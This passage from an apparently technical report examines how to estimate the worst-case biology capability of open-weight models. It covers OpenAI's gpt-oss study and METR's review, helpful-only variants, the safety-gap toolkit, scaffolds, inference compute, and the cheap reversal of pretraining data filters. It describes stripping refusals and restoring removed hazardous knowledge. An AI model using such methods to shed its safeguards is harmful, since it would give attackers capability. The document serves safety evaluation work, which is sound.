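There are two possible explanations for that. Perhaps more training could not have improved gpt-oss much, in which case OpenAI's estimate of the ceiling is a good one. Or perhaps the biology training was not good enough, and somebody with better data would make the model more capable. We can't tell which is right from the scores alone.

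### What OpenAI did not try

OpenAI admits to several gaps that could make its worst-case estimate too low. Its fine-tuning dataset was fairly small and covered only some of the relevant skills. Its scaffolds gave the model little more than a browser or a terminal. OpenAI also did not give gpt-oss specialised biology programs, combine it with other models, or use software that divides a job among several copies of a model.

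OpenAI tried a few more elaborate methods in cybersecurity, such as having the model propose several next steps and choose the best. None added more than four percentage points. One outside reviewer asked OpenAI to use a similar method on all the evaluations, but OpenAI declined because it expected little further gain.

That is weak evidence about biology. In OpenAI's own results, browsing helped a great deal in biology but hardly at all in cybersecurity, and the cybersecurity model did not try to browse on 74% of its attempts. A scaffold that fails in one field could easily succeed in the other.

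OpenAI also did not try further pretraining to restore the biology material it had removed or reduced before training gpt-oss. An attacker with a large collection of scientific papers might do so. This gap matters because reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model to make better use of what it already knows, and OpenAI observes that many harmful capabilities depend more on knowledge of the world than on reasoning.

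The comparison with rival models has a different bias. OpenAI did not have the capacity to fine-tune DeepSeek, Kimi or Qwen in the same way, and it ran them without browsing on its own tests. As a rough substitute, it also looked at Perplexity Deep Research, a search product apparently built on DeepSeek R1. The rivals' true worst-case scores are probably higher than those OpenAI reported, so the comparison overstates gpt-oss's lead and therefore what its release added. Because of the gaps in OpenAI's own training, however, the results understate how capable gpt-oss could become.

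Random error also makes small differences hard to interpret. Some confidence intervals were several points wide, about the size of the lead over DeepSeek on SecureBio's tests. OpenAI adds that scores leave out things that matter to an attacker, such as how easy a model is to fine-tune and how often it makes things up.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to examine the method before release: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities. They made 22 recommendations in all, and OpenAI says it acted on 11 of them.

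METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine. In its own table, METR counts eight as implemented, and it regards one other as partly addressed.

The reviewers improved the study. OpenAI corrected an early version of ProtocolQA that had overstated the models' performance, then retested every model. METR recommended the synthetic dataset of faulty procedures and the experiment with repeated answers. OpenAI added TroubleshootingBench after reviewers asked for a test whose answers had not leaked onto the internet.

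METR paid special attention to ProtocolQA because o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests. If OpenAI's verdict depended on how many baselines a model beat, the ProtocolQA result could determine whether the model was rated High. One reviewer suggested leaving ProtocolQA out of the decision because it imperfectly represents real troubleshooting. OpenAI kept it, saying that no other test gave the same information.

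METR therefore asked OpenAI to publish a clear rule for classifying a model as High, including which baselines the model would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgment. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it did not disclose them, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

Without the rule, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how close gpt-oss came to High. OpenAI's decisions on other models don't make this clearer. It later treated GPT-6 Astra as High although the model missed the ProtocolQA threshold. In 2025, it had judged o3 below High. By METR's account, o3 had also missed only ProtocolQA among the original four tests. The tests and baselines were not identical, and OpenAI may have had good reasons for both decisions, but it has not published a rule that explains them.

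Developers can write such rules down. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) sets out rules for trials in which people draft chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attack plans with or without a model. It specifies who may take part, which threats count and how experts should compare the plans, and it requires a difference between the two groups that is both statistically significant and large enough to matter. Benchmarks would need different criteria, but developers could state those openly too.

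METR's task was narrow. OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, which favoured modest changes over new research. METR did not assess the model's capabilities as a whole or whether OpenAI should release it. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's published account. METR says it removed one reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request and that its conclusions did not change.

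The most important omission is the case of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for its own research and publishes the new weights. METR says in a footnote that this would fall outside OpenAI's threat model, and OpenAI did not ask METR to consider it. The start-up might intend no harm, but OpenAI acknowledges that training a model for ordinary science could produce dangerous skill as a by-product.

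OpenAI's result therefore does not cover an attacker who downloads the start-up's model, like the attacker with $1,000 who downloaded a derivative in the earlier example. Nobody needs to act maliciously before that download.

### Inkling and the limits of removing refusals

In July 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published the weights of Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters, about eight times as many as gpt-oss-120b. Unlike gpt-oss, Inkling can process images and audio, so it could in principle interpret a photograph from a laboratory. The company's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) covers a second model, released two weeks after Inkling.

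Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes three kinds of test. The company's own evaluations covered dangerous knowledge and the ability to apply it. Four outside organisations then tested Inkling, including the research group FAR.AI, which handled CBRN and cybersecurity. Finally, Thinking Machines fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests and tested these helpful-only variants on dangerous tasks. It found no new uplift from the variants and judged them comparable to open-weight models already available for download.

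The last test, which Thinking Machines presents as a way to "elicit worst-case capabilities", is much milder than OpenAI's. Training a model to comply makes it refuse less, but does not teach it more biology or make it better at searching for information. In the earlier notation, a helpful-only test gives M(w, a) for one addition, the removal of refusals. OpenAI combined that addition with biology training and browsing, and looked for the highest score.

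The released gpt-oss model seldom refused on three of OpenAI's four tests, so a helpful-only variant would have scored about the same on them. If OpenAI had tested only that variant, it would have learned something new from just the long-form test.

Thinking Machines could reply that OpenAI's extra training added little and that helpful-only tests cost far less. That defence is reasonable if its helpful-only variants also had web access, because removing refusals and adding browsing together accounted for most of the gains in gpt-oss. Thinking Machines does not say whether the variants had web access.

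Inkling does much better on general questions when it can use tools. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports 29.7% without tools and 46.0% with them. The corresponding scores for gpt-oss-120b were 14.9% and 19.0%. Inkling's 16-point gain is a good reason to test a helpful-only variant with tools as well, although the exam is not a biology test and the two companies may have used different tools.

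The company's conclusion is also hard to check because Thinking Machines published no biology scores or expert baselines. The safety results in the model card are mostly about refusals. For example, Inkling scored 98.6% on StrongREJECT, which measures how well a model resists harmful requests. But the company says that developers cannot treat refusals as a durable safeguard in an open-weight model, and it expects attackers to remove them.

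Inkling's size gives it some protection from attackers with little money. Even the compressed version needs at least 600 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips, whereas gpt-oss-120b fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip. But the memory requirement will not stop the well-funded attacker OpenAI had in mind, and other companies already rent out access to Inkling.

Thinking Machines says that neither model is at the frontier and that it will have to change its approach as its models get closer. It also claims only that Inkling adds no material risk beyond existing open-weight models, which is easier to support than a claim about the most Inkling could ever do.

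### How the gap grows with model size

*The Safety Gap Toolkit*, from FAR.AI, also helps explain why removing safeguards makes a bigger difference in larger models. The researchers tested Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, measuring each model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio and how often it complied with dangerous biology requests, before and after removing its safeguards.

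Accuracy rose from about 55% in the smallest model to about 85% in the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. But removing them did increase compliance with dangerous requests, from under 5% in most of the original models to up to 95% in some of the altered ones.

The product of the two is the toolkit's measure of effective dangerous capability, and the researchers call the difference made by removing safeguards the safety gap. Because accuracy stays about the same, the gap is roughly

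accuracy × (compliance after removal − compliance before removal)

The table applies this formula to the smallest and largest models, with the simplifying assumption that compliance rises from 5% to 95% in both.

| | 1 billion parameters | 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on WMDP-Bio | 55% | 85% |
| Effective capability with safeguards | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Effective capability without safeguards | 0.52 | 0.81 |
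| Safety gap | 0.50 | 0.77 |

With the safeguards on, the two models look almost equally harmless. The larger one has the wider gap because it knows more, even though its refusals are no weaker in this example. The formula probably understates the difference between the two gaps, since guessing alone would get about 25% of the questions right. After a standard correction for guessing, accuracy is about 40% for the small model and 80% for the large one, so the large model's gap is 0.72, twice the small model's 0.36.

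The stable accuracy also supports the main criticism of helpful-only tests. In these models, removing safeguards revealed knowledge that multiple-choice questions had already measured, without adding any.

A poorly made helpful-only variant can look less capable than the original model. When the researchers removed safeguards by fine-tuning, the quality of the models' written answers to harmless questions typically fell by 10 to 30 percentage points, but their multiple-choice scores barely changed. The loss was smaller in larger models, and another method of removing refusals largely avoided it. Developers therefore need to check that their variants can still write good long answers, as OpenAI's variant did on Gryphon Free Response.

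The evidence comes from two older model families, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, which have fairly basic safeguards. Models built to resist tampering might show a smaller gap, but the researchers point out that earlier attempts to build in such resistance have been brittle.

### Other open-weight releases

When the FAR.AI researchers published the toolkit in July 2025, they knew of no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their leading open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Meta said it had assessed CBRN risks but did not report its methods or results. Alibaba published a short set of refusal tests for Qwen 2.5, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations for R1.

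Developers still run large-scale tests on models as shipped. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models with up to 375 billion parameters, released in November 2026. The developers graded 16,458 answers from each model across 88 conversational safety tasks. They also ran 311 agent tasks, which included malicious requests and attempts to hijack the agent through instructions hidden in the material it reads.

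Like other tests of a model as shipped, these are a poor guide to what someone could get from the model after fine-tuning. Inkling's helpful-only test was more informative, and OpenAI's study was more informative still.

The test a model gets depends largely on who releases it. In February 2026, CFG found that safety practices differed widely between developers and between countries, and that there was no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release an advanced model openly.

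## Retrieval, tools and agent scaffolds

The simplest additions leave the published weights unchanged. Connecting a model to a search engine, or running it inside better software, requires no training data and little expertise in machine learning. In the earlier notation, w stays fixed and only a changes, but M(w, a) can still change a great deal.

### What each addition supplies

Retrieval supplies facts the model lacks and can draw on documents written after it was trained. A test without retrieval measures what the model learned in training, but a user with a search engine also benefits from the model's ability to interpret the documents it retrieves.

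Tools give a language model exact computation and access to data. A model makes mistakes in long calculations and cannot read a very large file at once, but it can write a short program that does the work. According to *A Research Agent for All Biology*, Claude 4 Sonnet alone correctly diagnosed patients from their full genomes about 5% of the time, while Biomni, an agent with a large collection of biology software and databases, did so about 85% of the time. A genome has about three billion letters, far more than fits in a prompt, so the low score mostly reflects the missing tools.

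A scaffold is software that lets a model keep working on a task over many steps. In the common ReAct design, the model proposes a step, the software carries it out and adds the result to the conversation, and the cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer. Scaffolds can also keep notes, summarise old material or run several copies of a model. A test that allows only one answer cannot measure whether the model would notice and correct a mistake.

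*BioMedArena* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) added retrieval, tools and agent scaffolds one after another to the closed model Claude Sonnet 4.5. It tested the model on BixBench, which covers analysis of biological data, and HLE-Gold, a selection from Humanity's Last Exam.

| Set-up | HLE-Gold | BixBench |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 20.8% | 17.1% |
| One round of tool use | 27.5% | 28.3% |
| ReAct loop with planning and summaries | 32.2% | 34.1% |
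| Several independent runs and a majority vote | 35.6% | 35.6% |

On BixBench, the tools added 11 points, the loop another 6 and the vote between 1 and 2. The full set-up doubled the score without any change to the model. Wu and colleagues report that all 12 models they tried, including five open ones, improved with their components.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Eleven points on BixBench and 7 on HLE-Gold are hard to compare, because a point may be harder to earn on one test than on the other. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have had to increase the training computation to get the same improvement. The calculation has four steps:

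1. Take a model trained with an amount of computation C and measure its score, p.
2. Add the enhancement and measure the new score, p*.
3. Estimate C′, the training computation that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Davidson and colleagues sorted enhancements into five types:

- Tool enhancements teach a model to use something like a web browser.
- Prompting enhancements change the input, for instance by including solved examples or asking for step-by-step reasoning.
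- Scaffolding enhancements organise the model's work and pass information between copies of it.
- Solution-choice enhancements produce many answers and select one.
- Data enhancements produce more or better examples for fine-tuning.

Data enhancements change the weights. So did most tool enhancements at the time, since models had to learn how to call a tool.

Toolformer shows how the conversion works. Its developers took GPT-J, an open-weight model with about 6 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. GPT-J took about 1.5 × 10²² operations to train. GPT-3, a much larger model without tools, took about 3.1 × 10²³. Toolformer beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates, so its gain on those tests was more than

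(3.1 × 10²³) ÷ (1.5 × 10²²) ≈ 20.7

Fine-tuning Toolformer used about 0.1% of the original training computation. The model showed no significant improvement on translation, even though one of its tools was a translator, so its gain on that test was a factor of about 1. How much an addition helps therefore depends heavily on the test.

Across 14 examples, Davidson and colleagues found that most enhancements improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training computation would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning usually took less than 1% of the computation used in the original training. Some enhancements greatly increased the computation needed to run the model, in one case by a factor of 200.

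A developer could use such figures to set a safety margin. If each tenfold increase in training computation adds 8 points on a biology test, a gain of 5 is worth 8 × log₁₀ 5, or about 5.6 points, which is within the 8-point margin in the earlier example. A gain of 20 is worth about 10.4 points, which exceeds the margin.

The figures are too rough for a calculation like this to be reliable. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and the papers they drew on may have used tests that favored their methods. If extra training barely improves a score, even a small improvement from a tool looks like an enormous gain. If a model without tools cannot do the task at all, as with the genome, the unit is meaningless. Davidson and colleagues therefore gave no figure for several scaffolds.

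Their estimates are also mostly for models of GPT-3's generation. Developers now train models to follow instructions, reason step by step and use tools before release, so a model's score at release already includes much of the gains Davidson and colleagues measured. They found smaller gains from step-by-step prompting in newer models. It would therefore be a mistake to apply a factor of 20 from 2023 to the score of a model released in 2026.

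### What scaffolds and extra computation add now

Barnett and Thiergart suggested that newer models might depend less on scaffolds. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, made the same prediction in advance and found that it failed. He ran five closed models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of general multi-step tasks that involve browsing and reading files. On the harder tasks, the choice of scaffold changed the score of Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable Anthropic model in the study, by 28 percentage points, but changed GPT-5.5's score by only 6.

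The 28-point difference excludes attempts affected by a software fault and falls to 14 points when they are included. The weakest scaffold for Opus on these tasks had a different web tool from the other two, so the tool may explain part of the gap. Starace also ran every model with its built-in reasoning mode off, which may have made scaffolds with a separate planning stage look more valuable than they would be in normal use.

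Scaffolds also tend to make a model use more computation, which can raise scores by itself. Researchers call this computation inference compute and often measure it in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), let six models use far more inference compute than usual. The average gains were as follows.

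| Test | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Computer tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
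| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

None of these is a biology test, and the two most like one, Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, give opposite results. AISI's *More compute, more capability* offers an explanation. Extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, such as by running a program, and helps little when feedback is weak or missing.

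The Humanity's Last Exam results fit this explanation. Models gained 15.5 points with feedback from the software on whether each answer was right, and 8.3 points without it. Even the lower figure overstates what a real user, who has no answer key, would gain, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its answers was correct.

Extra computation should therefore help less on written biology questions than on agent tasks that involve software. ReproBAIT, in which an agent rebuilds a published biological AI tool, looks more like programming, since the agent can run its code and see whether it works. Cybersecurity tasks also give clear feedback. AISI estimated that the best models could reliably complete cybersecurity tasks that take a skilled human about 2 hours when given 2.5 million tokens, and about 14 hours when given 50 million. With a low budget, models run out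 of tokens on the longest tasks first, and a would-be attacker would most need help with a long project.

It is often unclear whether an improvement comes from a better scaffold or a bigger budget. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), ranking the scaffolds by their scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, gave the same order as ranking them by how much they cost to run. The cause doesn't matter to an attacker, but it matters to a tester, because if the gain came from computation, testing with a larger budget at release would have revealed it without the new scaffold.

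### Biology agents built on open weights

Scientists have turned open-weight models into capable biology agents for legitimate research. FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, did so within months of Meta's release of Llama 3.1 in 2024. In *Aviary*, Narayanan, Ponnapati and colleagues (2024) gave the smallest Llama 3.1 model, which has 8 billion parameters, software for working with DNA sequences and searching scientific papers.

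With tools but no fine-tuning, the agent answered 1% of questions correctly on SeqQA, a set of textbook-style questions about DNA sequences. The researchers then fine-tuned it, first on a larger model's successful attempts and then on its own. Fine-tuning and majority voting together raised the score to 89%. On LitQA2, which asks about findings in particular papers, training raised the score from 30% to 72%.

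The trained agent also cost less than a tenth of a cent per attempt at a SeqQA question, about a hundredth of what Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost, and it could beat Claude on that test by voting across several attempts. Testing Llama 3.1 8B as shipped would have given no indication that this was possible.

Gao, Noori and colleagues (2026) did something similar with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, in *An AI agent for treatment reasoning over a biomedical tool universe*. Their agent, ATHENA-R1, chooses patients' treatments using 212 tools that look up drug labels and other medical data. The Biomni project built Biomni-R0 by training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on records of agents at work.

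| Agent | Test | Before | After | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviary (Llama 3.1 8B) | SeqQA | 1% | 89% | Training and voting |
| Aviary (Llama 3.1 8B) | LitQA2 | 30% | 72% | Training |
| ATHENA-R1 (Qwen3-8B) | Patient treatment cases | 39.2% | 74.8% | Training in the use of tools |
| Biomni-R0 (Qwen 32B) | WMDP biology and chemistry | 74.6% | 78.5% | Scaffold only |

The three large gains all involved changes to the weights. Only the last row isolates a scaffold, where the gain was 4 points. There are two reasons to be careful about concluding from this that tools and scaffolds matter little without training.

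The small net gain is the result of much larger changes in both directions. According to *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026), the scaffold corrected nearly half of the questions that Biomni-R0 got wrong on its own, or about 12% of the whole test. Since the total rose by only 4 points, the scaffold must also have made the model get about 8% wrong that it had answered correctly alone. A user who could tell which of the two answers to trust would score considerably higher than the model did with or without the scaffold.

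The other is that developers of newer models do much of the training themselves. Gpt-oss and Inkling, for example, could already use tools at release, so someone can add a search engine or a biology database without first training them to use it.

Open-weight models can also compete with closed models on demanding biomedical work. *S1-NexusAgent* (2026) reports that Biomni-R0, an open-weight model, scored 66.9% on Biomni-Eval1, which covers ten kinds of task in genomics, diagnosis and molecular biology. That score was the best published result until a newer scaffold running Claude 4.5 Sonnet reached 76.07%.

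The blog post *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) gives a more informal example from September 2026. Two researchers put one molecular biology question to several models in a scaffold that could search for and read papers. An expert gave the open-weight models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 85% each when they ran at maximum effort. The closed Claude Opus 5 got 75% at a lower effort setting, and Opus 5.5 refused to answer. DeepSeek's answer cost five cents, and its mark fell to 60% at the lower setting. The test used a single prompt marked by one person, and nobody ran the models without search, so it cannot measure how much search helped.

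### When scaffolds add little

The best evidence that scaffolds are unimportant comes from Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*. They ran more than 25,000 trials of science agents in eight fields, mostly in chemistry and materials science, using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b. In a statistical analysis of the agents' success, the underlying model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation and the scaffold for 1.5%.

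Those percentages depend on what the researchers chose to vary. They compared three very different models but only two scaffolds, both standard designs with the same tools. Comparing an agent with tools to a model without them would have given the set-up a much larger share. The developer of an open-weight model also faces a different question, because the model is fixed at release and only the additions to it can vary.

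More varied scaffolds can produce larger differences in biology scores. *HeurekaBench* (2026), a test of data analysis for single-cell biology, compared three specialised agents that all ran on Claude 4 Sonnet. Their accuracies were 27.8%, 44.4% and 50.0%.

Some additions lower scores. In *Operon-S1* (2026), several programs for supervising a biomedical agent changed its scores by about −4 to +1 percentage points. But the agent already scored about 98% on one test and 94% on the other, so it had little room to improve. Narayanan and colleagues found that a calculator lowered scores on school mathematics, probably because the models were not used to working that way.

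Gao and colleagues found that GPT-5 did worse when it had the option of using ATHENA-R1's tools than it had without them, although it used them in only 1% of cases. Requiring it to use the tools did not restore its score. They conclude that GPT-5 lacked the learned skill of working with the tools' results. But they had trained their own agent for this work and had not trained GPT-5, so the result shows how badly a model can do when it is given tools without further training. It does not establish how well GPT-5 could do with more effort.

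These results suggest that a model gains most from being given something it lacks, such as access to a data file it could not otherwise read. Once it has suitable tools and a competent agent loop, replacing one good scaffold with another usually matters less, though it can still change the score by 10 or 20 points. A release test without tools can therefore be badly wrong, and one with good tools can still be wrong by more than a typical safety margin.

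### Whether today's best tools can stand in for future ones

Davidson and colleagues recommend testing a model with the best enhancements available and treating the result as a lower bound. They add that a developer who monitors how people use a model may need a smaller safety buffer, because it can step in when someone builds a dangerous enhancement. Open-weight developers cannot monitor use or step in this way, so they depend more on the original test.

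Many tests are not designed to find the most a model can do. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens and a simple scaffold in its cybersecurity time-horizon tests, because without the limit the models succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon. AISI says this understates what they can do. The limit makes sense for comparing models, but a developer deciding whether to publish weights needs tests that allow many more tokens.

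A sensible budget limit can also become outdated. AISI found that, until late 2025, extra budget rarely changed results on cybersecurity tasks because models got stuck. Models released since November 2025 have made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger. A tester who kept the old limit would have underestimated these models without any warning.

This is less alarming for weights that are already public, because the change came with new models and nothing suggests that older ones became able to use a larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that the two oldest models in their study stopped improving on FrontierMath at a smaller budget than most of the newer ones. If testers keep raising the budget until a model's score levels off, they have reasonable evidence that a larger budget will not help that model. A score that is still rising when they stop is only a lower bound, and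 falling prices will let more people exceed it.

A level score applies only to the scaffold that produced it. *ReCreate* (2026) compares five leading scaffolds, all running GPT-4o, on 300 software problems. The best scaffold solved 147 problems, but 184 were solved by at least one of the five, and only 52 were solved by all five. Testing with the best scaffold alone would have missed 37 problems that the same model could solve with the others. Some of that difference is probably luck, since running a single scaffold five times would also solve more problems than running it once. Even so, testers would get a better estimate by using several scaffolds and counting a task as within reach if any of them succeeds.

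Retrieval and tools are harder to cover in advance, because the model might later draw on papers that have not been written yet, or use a new program to perform the step at which it now fails. Testers can still imitate better tools than they have by giving the model the right documents instead of making it search, or by supplying the correct result of a calculation it cannot yet perform.

Ríos-García and colleagues tried an extreme version of this by giving agents part of the record of an earlier successful attempt, including the actions taken and their results, and letting them continue from there. In a machine-learning task with a well-defined procedure, one or two successful steps were enough to beat the usual score. In three fields that required more searching or testing of hypotheses, the agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution.

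A biology test built this way would tell a developer more than another run with the latest search engine. If a model failed even with help that no existing tool provides, a somewhat better tool would be unlikely to make it dangerous. If it succeeded after one or two pieces of help, the developer would know which missing tools had kept the score low and could judge how soon somebody might build them. The method covers only the help that testers think to supply, and its results apply only while the weights stay the same.

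## Further training, distillation and successor models

Fine-tuning a published model changes its weights, so test scores from the original are only indirect evidence about the modified model. For gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to anticipate such changes by doing some of the fine-tuning itself. But outsiders can also put back knowledge that a developer left out, or copy skills from a model that did not exist when the developer ran its tests.

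### Leaving knowledge out on purpose

Language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which they learn to predict a large amount of general text. A developer can remove hazardous biology from that text, so that an attacker has to supply the missing knowledge as well as undo the model's refusals. If this works, a low score on a release test is more informative, because it reflects a lack of knowledge rather than a refusal to answer.

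O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested the idea by training several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. One model got the unfiltered text. For the others, the researchers built a filter with two stages:

1. A program searched every document for keywords that another language model had drawn from about 24,000 biology documents. Roughly 92% of the pretraining documents passed this check and stayed in.
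2. A small classifier, which had learned partly from examples labelled by experts, read the documents that failed and decided which to discard.

The filter used less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed everything that matched the keywords.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the results with WMDP-Bio, but found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on it, so they made two harder versions. For the first, they removed the questions that three other models all answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. The second has 1,076 questions and hides the list of options, measuring instead the probability the model assigns to each answer. The filtered models scored at about chance on the version with hidden options. On the multiple-choice version, they scored above chance but below the unfiltered model.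 They showed no noticeable loss of general knowledge.

The researchers then tried to restore the models' knowledge. For comparison, they did the same to models protected by circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material.

| What the researchers did | Filtered model | Model with circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned it on unrelated text | Protection held | Protection soon failed |
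| Fine-tuned it on biology text | Resisted for up to 10,000 steps | Failed more than ten times sooner |
| Put a passage containing the answer in the prompt | Protection failed | Protection held |
| Fine-tuned it and supplied the passage | Protection failed | Protection failed |

The third row comes from 1,000 questions that the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when they could read the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage can also read it, so the model may add little. That reply is fair when one abstract contains the answer, but weaker when the work requires combining many papers. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model addressed the weakness in the third row, but no defense they tried withstood the test in the fourth row.

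The 10,000 steps of further training used 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of what the models had already been trained on. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing this safeguard would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anybody who can run 100 steps can probably run several thousand more. They expect good data to be harder to get, since WMDP's questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce even though they are fairly harmless.

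Filtering hazardous biology out of the training data makes a release test a more reliable guide to what the model can do when users try clever prompts, or after a company fine-tunes it for an unrelated purpose. It helps little when the model can look up the missing information. A developer that filters its data should therefore publish a second score, measured with relevant documents supplied to the model, because filtering can greatly lower the first score while barely changing the score the model gets with a search engine.

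### Why halving the biology data did little for gpt-oss

OpenAI had less encouraging results when it filtered hazardous text out of gpt-oss's pretraining data and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. To see whether the halving had mattered, it compared gpt-oss with its closed model o4-mini, which performed about as well on general tests but was trained without that cut. After training to remove refusals, the two models scored about the same on biology.

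One likely reason is that halving the biology text has a much weaker effect than removing it. A fact that appeared in a hundred documents still appears in about fifty. Suppose, for illustration, that each tenfold increase in biology text adds 8 points to a score. Halving the text would then lower the score by 8 × log₁₀ 2, or about 2.4 points, which would be hard to detect on most biology tests.

The comparison is also less controlled than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, where the models had the same design and the same amount of training. Gpt-oss and o4-mini differ in other ways, and some unrelated strength of gpt-oss could have hidden a real loss. Casper and colleagues conclude that how well filtering works may depend on how a developer does it. They add that model cards often omit how much data the developer removed, which makes results hard to compare.

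Having half as much biology text weakened gpt-oss only slightly, and OpenAI took this as a hopeful sign that an attacker might gain little by training the model on more. This is plausible for more text of the same kind, but the result is much weaker evidence about hazardous material that the filter removed completely, or about papers published since.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, provide better evidence on how thorough a filter has to be. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. For some models, they removed the documents that a classifier had marked as medical. For others, they kept the documents but hid the medical words and phrases.

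With medical words hidden during training, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents was far less effective, equivalent to cutting the computation thirtyfold. Models can still learn from short passages in documents on other subjects. Rathi and Radford mention that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from English pages that occasionally quoted French phrases.

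Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models, but the filtered models could still learn medicine afterwards. To catch up, the largest needed 13 times as much fine-tuning text as a model that had gone through unlearning, but only 1.5 times as much if the filter had worked on whole documents.

### Biological sequence models

Biological sequence models are trained to predict DNA or protein sequences rather than text. Their developers usually publish the weights, and some leave sequences from potentially dangerous viruses out of the training data. This filtering is hard to make effective because the models are small and most of the omitted sequences are public, so others could train the models on those sequences after release.

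Maiwald and colleagues used the design of ESM-2, a popular protein model, to train versions with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. They tested how well each version predicted the effects of mutations. As model size increased, the filtered versions improved 99% as much as the unfiltered ones on non-viral proteins, but only 36% as much on viral proteins.

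Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance at every model size, and for the largest model this cost less than $80 of computing time. Training on permitted data also recovered some of the lost performance. On one measure, fine-tuning only on laboratory results for non-viral proteins closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model. A scientist with no interest in viruses could therefore partly undo the filter by accident. O'Brien and colleagues did not see this effect when they fine-tuned their language models on unrelated text.

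Wei, Che and colleagues (*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, 2025) examined Evo 2, a DNA model whose training data deliberately excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version on some of the excluded sequences and tested it on others. The model quickly improved on species closely related to those in the new data, but much less or not at all on more distant ones.

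Fine-tuning also raised the average correlation between the model's predictions and laboratory measurements of mutations from 0.034 to 0.164, close to the figure for the unfiltered ESM-2. That is still a weak correlation, so fine-tuning recovered only a modest ability. Wei and colleagues found some of the relevant information in the model's internal signals even before fine-tuning, which suggests that filtering had not removed it completely.

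Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, also fine-tuned Evo 2 on viral data excluded from its original training, and some of its abilities improved. Maiwald and colleagues note that there is no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with, so nobody knows how much of the lost ability came back. They avoid this problem in their own study by training both filtered and unfiltered models.

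All of these tests measure prediction, and no benchmark yet translates prediction scores into a measure of the ability to cause harm. Their results on the durability of filtering are fairly consistent, though. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that filtering slows or deters attackers but doesn't block them when both the data and the weights are public.

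### How distillation works

Filtering controls what a model learns from its original developer. Distillation lets it learn from another model, and usually goes as follows:

1. Somebody chooses a strong model as the teacher and another model, often a smaller one, as the student.
2. The teacher answers a large set of questions, writing out its reasoning as well as its conclusions.
3. A program or another model checks the answers and discards the bad ones.
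4. The student trains on the rest, learning to predict each token of the teacher's answer from the question and the tokens so far.

In symbols, let x be the question and y₁, y₂, … the tokens of the teacher's answer. Training adjusts the student's weights to make this sum as large as possible:

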